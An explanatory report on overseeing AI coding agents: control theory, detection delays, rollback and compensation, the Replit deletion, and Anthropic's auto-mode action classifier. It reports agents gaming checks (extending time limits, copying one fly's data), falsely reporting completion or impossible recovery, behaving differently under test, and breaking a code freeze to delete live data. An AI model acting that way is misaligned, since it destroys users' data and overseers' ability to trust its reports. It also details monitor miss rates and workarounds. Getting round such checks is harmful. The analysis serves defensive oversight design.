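To calculate stability, however, an engineer needs to know how the machine responds to a given input. Researchers are trying to find this out for language models, and the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes studies that treat the models as dynamical systems and analyse their controllability and observability. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) covers the reverse of the programmer's arrangement, in which a language model slowly supervises ordinary controllers. It argues that the tools of control theory transfer directly to such systems, but that researchers still lack a bound on how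 wrong the language model can be. An engineer who knows that a compass is never more than 2° out can calculate that a ship will be at most about 3.5 km off its line after 100 km. Nobody can yet do the same for an agent's edits, so only the general limits carry over to agents, not the numerical stability limit.

### A goal in words

A heading of 090° fully specifies an autopilot's goal, but an instruction in words leaves much unsaid, and the person giving it may work out part of what they want only after seeing the results. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research-group leader whose agent answers her messages and arranges her meetings. The agent has a good local reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision,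 because students tend to ask at short notice. The agent made no error by the leader's instructions, because she had never written down that students matter more than journalists.

Schrills and Franke reply that settling the goal is itself a control loop. A writing assistant that lacks information about the right tone can draft several openings for the user to choose from, and a user who sees the assistant pursuing the wrong aim can restate the goal. The user and the assistant needn't represent the goal identically, but they need "reference consonance", meaning that the aims and methods of one don't contradict those of the other. For example, a driver may think about how long a journey takes while the navigation software works with arrival times.

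This keeps the structure of the control model, but the added loop is hard to measure. The group leader has to compare her agent's apparent priorities with her own, and no display shows either. She also can't correct her instructions until she has seen results, so a preference that shows only in a week's pattern of results takes at least a week to notice. Schrills and Franke describe their model as a framework for organising design and leave later studies to test its predictions. AI agents differ from older machines partly in degree, since plant operators also had to infer detailed goals from general commands.

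### Means that nobody listed

An autopilot that holds a course can only move the rudder, while an agent with access to a command line can do almost anything its permissions allow. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh argue that people who give an agent a goal delegate discretion as well as work, because the agent also decides how to pursue it.

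A supervisor can't prepare a separate response to every action such a system might take, but she may not need to, because she can restrict what any of its actions can affect. If the time limit runs on a separate computer that the agent can't access, it will hold even against methods nobody has imagined. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a service can check and record a request more easily when the agent must name a specific operation and its inputs. It also suggests that a laboratory agent confined to approved procedures, behind safety interlocks, may deserve more trust than a seemingly less consequential agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

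Restrictions work less well when each action is acceptable but their combined effect isn't. In another example from Baum and colleagues, the group leader's agent forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time for a sensible reason, until it is circulating far more widely than she would allow. A ban on forwarding would also block legitimate exchanges. A cap of two recipients per manuscript would have worked, but someone would have had to think of counting recipients. People also often use an agent because it can find a way of doing the task that they hadn't thought of, and tight restrictions remove some of that benefit.

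### Knowledge that goes out of date

A supervisor learns from experience where a machine tends to fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats an agent's behaviour as the product of a whole system that includes the model, the environment, and the "harness", the software that supplies the model with instructions, memory and tools. A change to any of these can change what the agent does, even if its name and interface stay the same.

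Suppose the programmer has watched 200 similar runs without seeing a serious fault. If the runs are independent, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of runs go seriously wrong. If the supplier then replaces the model, those 200 runs may be weak evidence of the new fault rate. Even an unchanged agent may handle the same task differently from one run to the next. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) add in *Human control of AI systems* that when behaviour varies this much, operators find it hard to know what abnormal behaviour looks like.

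A defender of the control model can reply that feedback is useful because processes change, but supervisors learn slowly from feedback when failures are rare. The pilots in the tracking experiments adjusted to each new machine while seeing their errors continuously. If a new version of an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 actions, its supervisor may work with it for weeks before seeing enough failures to learn where they occur. A company can shorten this period by testing each new version on a fixed set of tasks before anyone relies on it, although the tests reveal only the kinds of fault that those tasks can trigger.

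### When the agent writes the report

Much of what a supervisor sees is the agent's own account of its work. Passi and Singh warn that such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to make deployed agents fail. Some agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't.

Reading the full record instead can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two of the cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this question. Checking how they reached the answer meant reading 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour.

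Operators faced misleading instruments before AI agents, as the crew of Air France 447 did. The programmer needs a way to check the actual result, like the telltales in Wiener's signal tower. Instead of relying on her agent's summary, she can put a discounted item through the shop's checkout and compare the charge with the correct price. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues more generally that success, compliance with rules and important side effects should all be checkable from evidence outside the model's own account. Such evidence is easy to get for a checkout price, but much harder to get for a legal memo that may have left out an important case.

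An agent may also behave better when its situation looks like a test. A supervisor who relies on the test results will then trust it too much in ordinary work. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar problem, because their software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only then. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an agent could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. A supervisor can likewise check samples of an agent's ordinary work, but these seldom contain dangerous situations. Someone therefore has to stage such situations, and the agent may respond to signs that they are staged.

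### One fly for the whole group

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, do ordinary research tasks. The team runs each agent on repeatable tasks, then examines its output, logs and failures. In one task, the agent had to use recordings of walking fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly, then averages those across the group.

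The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had copied one fly's data and used them for all the others. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". For example, if five hypothetical flies average 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 millimetres a second, the group's average is 12. An agent that uses only the third fly's data also gets 12, but one that uses only the second's gets 9.

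Passi and Singh call the space where such failures occur the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and at either step the work can drift from what the user wants. In the fly task, the goal was sound and the output was acceptable, but the agent skipped a step needed to make the result scientifically meaningful. In control terms, the test compared only the final figures with a reference and found almost no error, but the scientists' real reference also included the method.

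The team could have written the method into the instructions, but its members disagreed about how much to specify. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that they would learn little about the agent from its success. An ordinary user doesn't have this problem, but saves little effort by delegating a task if they have to spell out every step.

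Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret the steps as well as the result.
- **Control:** the user can limit the agent's tools, data and actions.
- **Intervention:** the user can stop, redirect or reverse the work in time.

These closely match what a supervisor needs in control terms: a mental model of the machine, observability, controllability and a short enough delay. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed mostly provide ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control, but neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

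The fly case is good evidence that checking outputs can miss a bad method, even when the checkers are expert scientists. It doesn't show how often this happens. It also isn't evidence about live monitoring, because the team reviewed only finished runs.

### Control through cooperation

Tsamados and colleagues think supervision is the wrong approach for systems built on foundation models, large models trained on vast amounts of data for many uses. Besides the systems' variable behaviour, they give four reasons. The systems process too much, too fast, for a person to follow. They can't reliably identify their own limits. Designers struggle to show people enough of what a system is doing without overwhelming them. And operators may feel less in control as the system does more, which can weaken their sense of responsibility.

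They describe supervision as "negative control", in which people step in only when something goes wrong. They prefer "positive control", in which a person contributes throughout and the division of work can change. This requires a shared picture of the task and of each partner's abilities, and good communication in both directions. Each partner must also be able to commit to an action so that the other can rely on it, and the two develop conventions as they work together. Since the 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods have similarly proposed that researchers study the person and machine as one "joint cognitive system" and ask how well the whole controls its process. Their view keeps the idea of control but treats the person and machine together as the controller.

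Supervision involves more than negative control. Tsamados and colleagues reproduce Sheridan's list of the supervisor's roles, which begins with planning and teaching, both done before anything goes wrong. Their strongest objection also applies to their own proposal, because a person can't easily share an understanding of the task with an unpredictable partner. They accept that this may be the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet.

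There is also little evidence that teaming works better in practice. They cite a review of 76 studies of human-machine teams, most of which used laboratory simulations and games. They also say supervision may become the main approach again if developers turn to more predictable systems.

### Settling more in advance

Baum and colleagues move much of the supervision to before and after the agent's work. If the group leader's agent handles 40 messages an hour and she spends a minute approving each action, approvals take up 40 minutes of every hour. They propose that she instead write a "normative agenda", which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. For example, she might write that student supervision has high priority and that the agent must ask before declining the same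 student twice. She later inspects the record for patterns, revises the agenda and lets the agent continue.

Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. In Sheridan's scheme, it shifts effort from monitoring to planning, instructing and learning. They intend it to complement intervention during the work, since the agenda also sets out when the agent must call on her. Much of it is feedforward, so it depends on what she can foresee. Inspection can catch what she didn't foresee, but by then some students may have gone a week without supervision.

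One objection is that an agenda in a file and a regular inspection report could create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues reply that their requirements make such pretence easier to recognise, but admit that the requirements can't prevent it. They conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if they can't make it follow an agenda, leave a readable record and take up revisions. In their view, current agents don't meet these conditions. Their argument is philosophical, and the questions they leave to experiments include how people would actually write agendas and how well they can inspect large volumes of work.

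### The same design or a different one?

In many cases, these views give different names to the same features. The programmer's coding agent has several examples.

| Feature | Supervisory control | Cooperation | Anticipatory oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written goal with limits | Planning and instructing | Shared picture of the task | Purposes and boundaries |
| The agent stops and asks in doubtful cases | Intervening | Communication | Handing a decision back |
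| The programmer reviews past runs and changes the instructions | Learning | Building conventions | Inspection and revision |

A company that had built these features could adopt any of the three vocabularies without changing its software.

Cooperation would lead to a different design if the programmer and agent divided the work as they went along. She might write the rounding function while the agent wrote the tests, and then they could swap. Bainbridge argues that people lose skill and current knowledge when they only monitor, so the programmer would keep more of both this way, but she would have less time to run other agents. Developers would also test the agent differently, because Tsamados and colleagues want them to measure how well people and AI systems perform together. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows why this matters, since the testers' own score didn't reveal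 how little they added to the automatic check.

Anticipatory oversight would change what the software records. Suppose the group leader's agent declined 30 of 300 meeting requests, including 12 of the 20 from students. If she can sort the refusals by who asked, she will see at once that the agent turned down 60% of the students' requests and about 6% of everyone else's, a pattern she could miss if she approved all 300 decisions one at a time.

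Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility has less effect on the design. They argue that the leader owes an explanation for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. This determines who must answer for the harm afterwards, but it doesn't by itself give her a better way to see or stop it.

The two views differ on what an agent should do when it could usefully take on more than its user gave it. Suppose the coding agent finds that the wrong totals come partly from the customer database, which it has no permission to change. If roles are open to renegotiation, the agent might take over the repair, but under an agenda it would have to ask. Asking is safer here because, as Tsamados and colleagues point out, these systems are poor at identifying what they can't do. A designer could combine the two views by letting the agent hand work back at any time but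 requiring the programmer's approval before it takes on anything new.

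## When can an AI agent's error be caught and undone in time?

An agent that must ask before taking on new work can still make a mistake in its existing work. Its supervisor then has to notice the mistake, find out what it affected and put it right before the harm becomes permanent.

### The time condition

Measured from the moment of the error, the supervisor succeeds only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

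Suppose the programmer's agent puts wrong addresses on a batch of orders at 2 p.m., and a courier collects the parcels at 5 p.m. If she notices at 3 p.m., spends an hour finding the affected orders and half an hour correcting them, she finishes at 4:30 p.m. If she notices at 4 p.m., she finishes half an hour after the courier has left. She can gain time by acting before she has found every affected order, for example by asking the courier to leave the whole batch until the next day. One error can also have several deadlines. If the same error caused the customers to be overcharged, she can still refund them next week.

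The time to detect depends on how often she checks and how good her checks are. Suppose she checks every T minutes and each check catches the error with probability q, independently of the others. Let m be the average number of checks she needs. She needs at least one, and with probability 1 − q it fails and leaves her where she started, so

m = 1 + (1 − q)·m,

which gives m = 1/q. The first check comes after T/2 on average, and each of the other 1/q − 1 adds T. The mean detection delay is therefore

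T/2 + T·(1/q − 1) = T·(1/q − 1/2).

If an agent acts every ten seconds and its supervisor checks every 15 minutes, an error goes unnoticed for an average of 7.5 minutes when every check succeeds, and the agent takes 45 further actions in that time. If half the checks succeed, the average delay is 22.5 minutes and the agent takes 135 further actions. If the supervisor caught only 13.6% of errors per check, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the agent would take an average of about 617 further actions before the error was caught.

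A supervisor who misses some errors should also check more often. The earlier formula assumed that every look finds the fault, and it gave a best interval of 20 minutes between looks for an agent that goes wrong once in 100 minutes. If a look finds the fault only half the time (q = 1/2), the best interval falls to about 11.5 minutes.

The average delay doesn't show how many errors she catches too late. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible after an hour, and diagnosis and repair take 30 minutes. She then has 30 minutes to notice the error, enough for two checks. If each check has an even chance of catching it, one error in four gets past both, even though the average delay is only 22.5 minutes.

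In practice, checks are seldom independent. If half of an agent's errors are obvious in the log and the other half don't appear there at all, a supervisor has an even chance of catching each new error the first time she reads the log, but rereading it won't help her find the errors she missed.

In two incidents in 2026, detection took days or weeks. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified them on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. On 18 June an agent opened files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. An affected organisation can't start its own repairs until it knows about the incident, so the condition must also include the time taken to tell it. These cases show that a supervisor can miss a deadline by weeks,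 though we can't infer a typical delay from two serious incidents.

### Which actions can be undone?

In automated planning, an action is called reversible if later actions can restore the state that existed before it (*POLAR*, 2026). An action is compensable if a later action can make amends for it without restoring that state. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but leaves two entries on their bank statement. An action is irreversible if later actions can neither restore the earlier state nor make amends.

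| Action | Example from the online shop | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file that has a saved copy | Correction afterwards |
| Compensable | Charging a customer too much | A remedy prepared in advance |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | A check beforehand |

These controls follow from the time condition. The harm from an irreversible action is immediately permanent, so no later check can be quick enough. With a compensable action, preparing the remedy in advance shortens the time to act. If the programmer has already written and tested a program that refunds every order in a list, she only has to find the orders. With a reversible action she can wait, and an approval prompt would use up attention that she needs for the irreversible ones.

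The same action can be reversible in one system and irreversible in another. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, point out that the tools that perform many ordinary software operations can't undo them. Dropping a database column discards its values, and regenerating a file can overwrite the source it came from. The order of actions can also matter. In one of their test tasks, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover colleagues' lost work, which survives only in unattached pieces of that history. Removing the passwords first permanently destroys the work. A supervisor who approved the two steps separately could easily miss this, because both steps are necessary.

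A reversible action may also become irreversible later. Replit, a company whose AI agent builds and runs apps for its customers, keeps a history of each app's live database so customers can restore it to an earlier moment. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the history covers 7 days on the cheaper plan and 28 days on the others. Suppose a customer checks the data once a week and has an even chance of noticing a wrong deletion each time. With a 7-day history, half of such deletions would go unnoticed until it was too late to restore the data, compared with one in 16 with a 28-day history.

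Designers can do some of this sorting before an agent runs. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), on agents that change their own software, recommends identifying irreversible side effects before switching on a new version and putting stricter controls on the actions that cause them. The *POLAR* system works out the steps that would undo an action and shows them to the person deciding whether to approve it. If it finds none, the person has good reason to read the approval prompt carefully.

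### Rollback and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to that state. A rollback works well if only the agent has changed anything since the checkpoint, but it can do damage if people have made changes too.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, use airline bookings to illustrate the problem. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, a program adds one, and three other customers then book seats. If the program has to withdraw its booking, restoring the saved total of 100 would erase the other three, so it should subtract one from the current 104 instead. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this a compensating transaction, where a transaction is a group of database changes that the system treats as a unit. It undoes the earlier action but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state.

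They proposed splitting a long job into a series of transactions T1, T2, …, Tn, each with its own compensating transaction C1, C2 and so on. They called the whole series a saga. The database system guarantees that it will run either

T1, T2, …, Tn

or, if the job fails after step j,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

If a program has to book five flights and fails on the fourth, the system cancels the third, then the second, then the first. Programmers can also add save-points within the job, so that after a failure the system cancels only the bookings made since the last save-point and continues from there.

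Compensating for an error gets harder once other people have acted on it. Suppose an agent changes the price of a £100 coat to £10, and 20 customers buy one before the programmer notices. She can restore the price in a second, but she still has to deal with the 20 sales. Korth's *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes the same problem inside a database. If a second transaction has read a value that the first one wrote, the system has to cancel the second when it undoes the first. That may force it to cancel others, with no limit on how many. Repairs therefore often take longer when an error is detected late.

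Some actions have only a weak remedy or none. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that a transaction that fires a missile may be impossible to undo. They suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. The bank must receive that instruction before it pays the cheque.

Rollback can't recall a sent message because the sender's checkpoint doesn't include what the recipient knows or has stored. A correction may persuade the recipient to ignore the message, but they will still have read it. Rollback can't recall leaked data either. If an agent leaks a password, the programmer can make the leaked copy useless by changing the password, but there is no similar remedy for a customer's leaked medical history.

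Rollback can make an agent repeat an action, such as sending a message or paying a refund. Suppose an agent refunds £10 and then returns to a checkpoint from before the refund. Its records no longer show the payment, so it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent systems have this problem unless they record which outside effects they have already released. One solution is to give every refund a unique number and have the payment service ignore any request whose number it has already processed. Planarian, another system the paper describes, stores a compensating action for each change to a remote service and runs those actions during a rollback. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed.

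A designer can also put the steps in a safer order. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, defines the pivot as the step after which a job can only go forward. Each step before the pivot needs a compensating action, and each step after it must be repeatable until it succeeds. If the shop's agent has to email customers about refunds, it should calculate every amount first and send the emails last. The best time for the programmer to check the amounts is just before the first email goes out.

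### Experiments with undo

Zhuang and colleagues gave AI agents a rewind command. At each decision by the language model, their system saves a checkpoint of the files in the agent's workspace and the model's context (the text the model works from). An agent that is not making progress can choose an earlier checkpoint. The system then restores the files and context and adds a note by the agent about what went wrong.

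They tested this on 82 engineering tasks with between 5 and 12 requirements each. The agent couldn't see the full list of requirements. Each time it submitted its work, a checking program told it the first requirement that the work failed to meet. If the same requirement came up five times in a row, the run counted as a failure. These are the results with the model GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
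|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Full rewind | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Rewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Rewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than having no rewind, presumably because the model then worked from a record that no longer matched the files. A supervisor can make the same mistake by telling an agent to forget its last attempt and start again while the results of that attempt are still on the disk. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) adds that rolling back the files can also cause a mismatch, because what the agent remembers about them may be out of date.

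In one task, the agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six that were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. Because of a wrong setting, the cataloguing program overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that couldn't rewind to an earlier state made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. A version that started from scratch after every failure recovered the six files each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs, corrected the setting and met all ten requirements.

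Rewind was less effective for agents that were already stuck. Zhuang and colleagues had agents continue 50 failed runs from the same point, with and without rewind. Agents completed 8% of these tasks without rewind and 30% with it, so most still failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks built by others, rewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The experiment provides little evidence about detection, because the checking program reported to the agent each time that something was wrong and roughly what. An agent or supervisor who doesn't know about an error has no reason to rewind. The system restores only files in the workspace and can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. The 87.8% therefore applies only to reversible errors that have already been detected by other means.

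Zhuang and colleagues also tried having a second AI system review every action for safety before it ran. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with this review than without it. That is a reason not to review everything, but it isn't evidence against reviewing dangerous actions, because most actions in these tasks could do no harm outside a test workspace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the same recovery measure rescues some runs but disrupts others.

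Few other experiments measure recovery. SagaLLM (2025) applies Garcia-Molina and Salem's idea to agents by preparing compensating actions while it plans a job and running them in reverse order if the job fails. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other stored state, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and almost none of those 27 measured how well it worked. The survey recommends deliberately corrupting an agent's data, then recording how often the system recovers, how much it loses and what resources recovery uses.

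### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's AI agent. He had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, and he says he gave this order eleven times in capital letters. After nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent could reach this data because the app's test and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin had not expected.

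The agent then gave him wrong information about recovery. On 19 July, one day after making the deletion public, he posted that the agent had called a rollback impossible and said it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his correction: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

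Accounts agree that the data was restored but differ on who restored it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, and Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice. An article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

Lemkin learned of the error in time to undo it and a working remedy existed, but the agent's diagnosis was false. If he had believed it, he might have started to rebuild the records by hand and never tried the rollback. The correct answer was easy to find in Replit's own introductory documentation, which, The Stack points out, described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from an agent. A supervisor should get information about recovery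 from the backup system or its documentation, not from the agent that caused the damage.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and pointed to the company's backups, which can restore a project with one click. Replit began separating test databases from live ones and keeping the agent away from live data by default. This protects customers better than a faster rollback would, because it prevents the agent from deleting live data in the first place.

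Users still need to know how to recover their data. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, an ordinary rollback doesn't restore any database unless the user selects an extra option, which restores only the test database. The user has to restore the live one separately. This makes sense because customers may have placed orders since the checkpoint, and a rollback that included the live database would erase them, just as it would erase the three airline bookings. But a user who used an ordinary rollback after a deletion like Lemkin's would recover the code without the records.

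### Stopping and recovering

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. If the agent has taken 135 actions since its error, the programmer has 136 to examine after she presses stop, including the error itself, and some of the later actions may depend on that error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

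A stop may also fail if it is only an instruction. On 20 July, after the database was back, Lemkin again told Replit's agent to freeze the code. The Register reports that, by his account, the agent broke the freeze within seconds. To be sure that an agent has stopped, someone has to end its program or withdraw its permissions.

An abrupt stop does harm if it leaves work in a state that was meant to last only a moment. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, a crash could leave a traveller with three of five seats and no way to complete the trip. They also describe a program that takes money out of one account, holds the amount in its own memory and later pays it into another account. If someone stops the program before the payment, the money is in neither account. They recommend recording it in the database as money in transit, so that it stays visible if the program stops. In the shop's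 half-converted order records, a similar label could show which format each record is in.

Stopping an agent is also harmful if the process it runs needs constant control. For example, an agent that runs the cooling in a computer room might switch the fans off for a minute to save power. If its supervisor stops the agent during that minute, the fans stay off. The supervisor needs a stop button that first puts the fans into a safe setting or hands them to a simple thermostat.

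Whether an agent should finish its current step before stopping depends on what that step does. If it is emailing a wrong price to 1,000 customers at one email a second, the programmer should stop it at once, because stopping between emails leaves nothing half-finished and a five-minute delay means 300 more wrong emails. If it is moving money between accounts, it should complete or reverse the transfer before it stops. A single stop button can't both halt the agent immediately and let it finish or reverse its step, so the programmer needs to know in advance which one her button does.

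Recovery programs can contain errors too. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, a saga with a faulty step stays unfinished until someone repairs that step. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore says that rollback should be a tested procedure. Restoring an agent's old instructions may not be enough if its memory, tools or settings have also changed. The programmer can rehearse on a copy of the shop's database by letting the agent start a job, stopping it at a random moment and timing how long she takes to restore everything. If she needs 40 minutes and the harm would be irreversible after an hour, she has 20 minutes to notice an error. If she checks every 15 minutes, she is guaranteed only one check in that time.

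## What can be done when the operator alone is not enough?

A supervisor who checks on an agent every 15 minutes can't stop an action that does permanent harm within a second. Approval prompts don't solve the problem either, since Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command about six times in seven. Her employer can help by putting a faster automatic monitor between her and the agent, or by sharing the supervision among people who can change things that she can't.

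### A check before each action

Claude Code's "auto mode" is a monitor of this kind. Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that sessions on every plan have started in it since version 2.1.283. Where auto mode isn't available, sessions start with manual approval.

According to Anthropic, tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later. Almost everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow the action.

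The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the same action before making a final decision. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
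|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. It makes the check less likely to block an action, but also better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, since d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 on the bell-curve model of signal detection.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. But if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

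The check's main task is to determine whether the user authorised the action, which is harder than spotting a dangerous command. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's history), and the agent tries to delete branches it finds on the shared server. The check should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

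When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the supervisor decides what to do. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. The classifier therefore adds a feedback loop that is slower than the agent's but faster than the supervisor's, and the supervisor hears only about problems the agent can't resolve.

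### Fewer harmful sessions

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to the use of their data. A grade of 7 covers harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

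Unlike the testers, these people had their own work at risk, but they were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The check was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it. People who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because their mistakes are more serious. The manual approval group would then have had more sessions with a high grade even if both methods worked equally well.

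The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 in each group caused serious harm, and the system flagged all of those. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 automatic ones, perhaps because they ran longer and contained more that could trigger a flag, the rate would be 2.4%, even though the two methods were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either group, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from this.

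A better experiment would randomly assign new users a starting mode and count serious harms per 1,000 sessions, including harms in a sample of sessions that the safety system hadn't flagged. Until someone runs it, the comparison is moderate evidence that the check works better than ordinary approval, but it gives a poor estimate of how much better.

### A harder test

An independent test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the instruction didn't specify what the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The check missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

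Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the kind of work was different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The 128 tasks are cases where it is hardest to judge whether the user has agreed. For example, an online shop's owner who says "remove the old test orders" clearly wants a clean-up, but hasn't said which orders count as old.

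The test also counted actions that the classifier never evaluates. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the check allows by design. This explains only part of the difference. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

The 17% figure is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Both figures are from the spring of 2026, before Anthropic changed the classifier.

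The share of an agent's dangerous actions that the check misses depends on how clearly the supervisor writes her instructions. If a quarter of those actions resembled the ones in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the check would miss 0.25 × 81% + 0.75 × 17%, or 33%, of them. She can lower that share by naming the orders, files or branches she means.

### False alarms and second attempts

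If one action in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example of a monitor, a check with Anthropic's error rates would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones in every 100,000. About 17% of its blocks would be correct, compared with 1.8% for the earlier monitor. The supervisor also doesn't have to read the 400 harmless actions, because each one goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way.

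This arrangement depends on a low rate of false alarms. At 0.4%, an agent would reach its twentieth false alarm and interrupt its supervisor after an average of 5,000 harmless actions. At the 32% that Ji and colleagues measured, it would do so after about 63, so on ambiguous work the supervisor would soon be approving actions by hand again.

Each new attempt also gives a dangerous action another chance to get through. If an agent keeps proposing dangerous actions and the check has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that one gets through before the third block is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Most second attempts are probably safe, since the agent has instructions to look for a safer path, but the added risk is a good reason to stop it after three blocks instead of ten.

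Excessive blocking does more harm when the agent cannot try again. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that predict which permissions a task will need and withhold the rest. One classifier withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, so those tasks would fail. Another did so in only 11% but left more unnecessary risk. The paper favors the stricter classifier where it only records what it would have withheld, and the more generous one where tasks have to finish.

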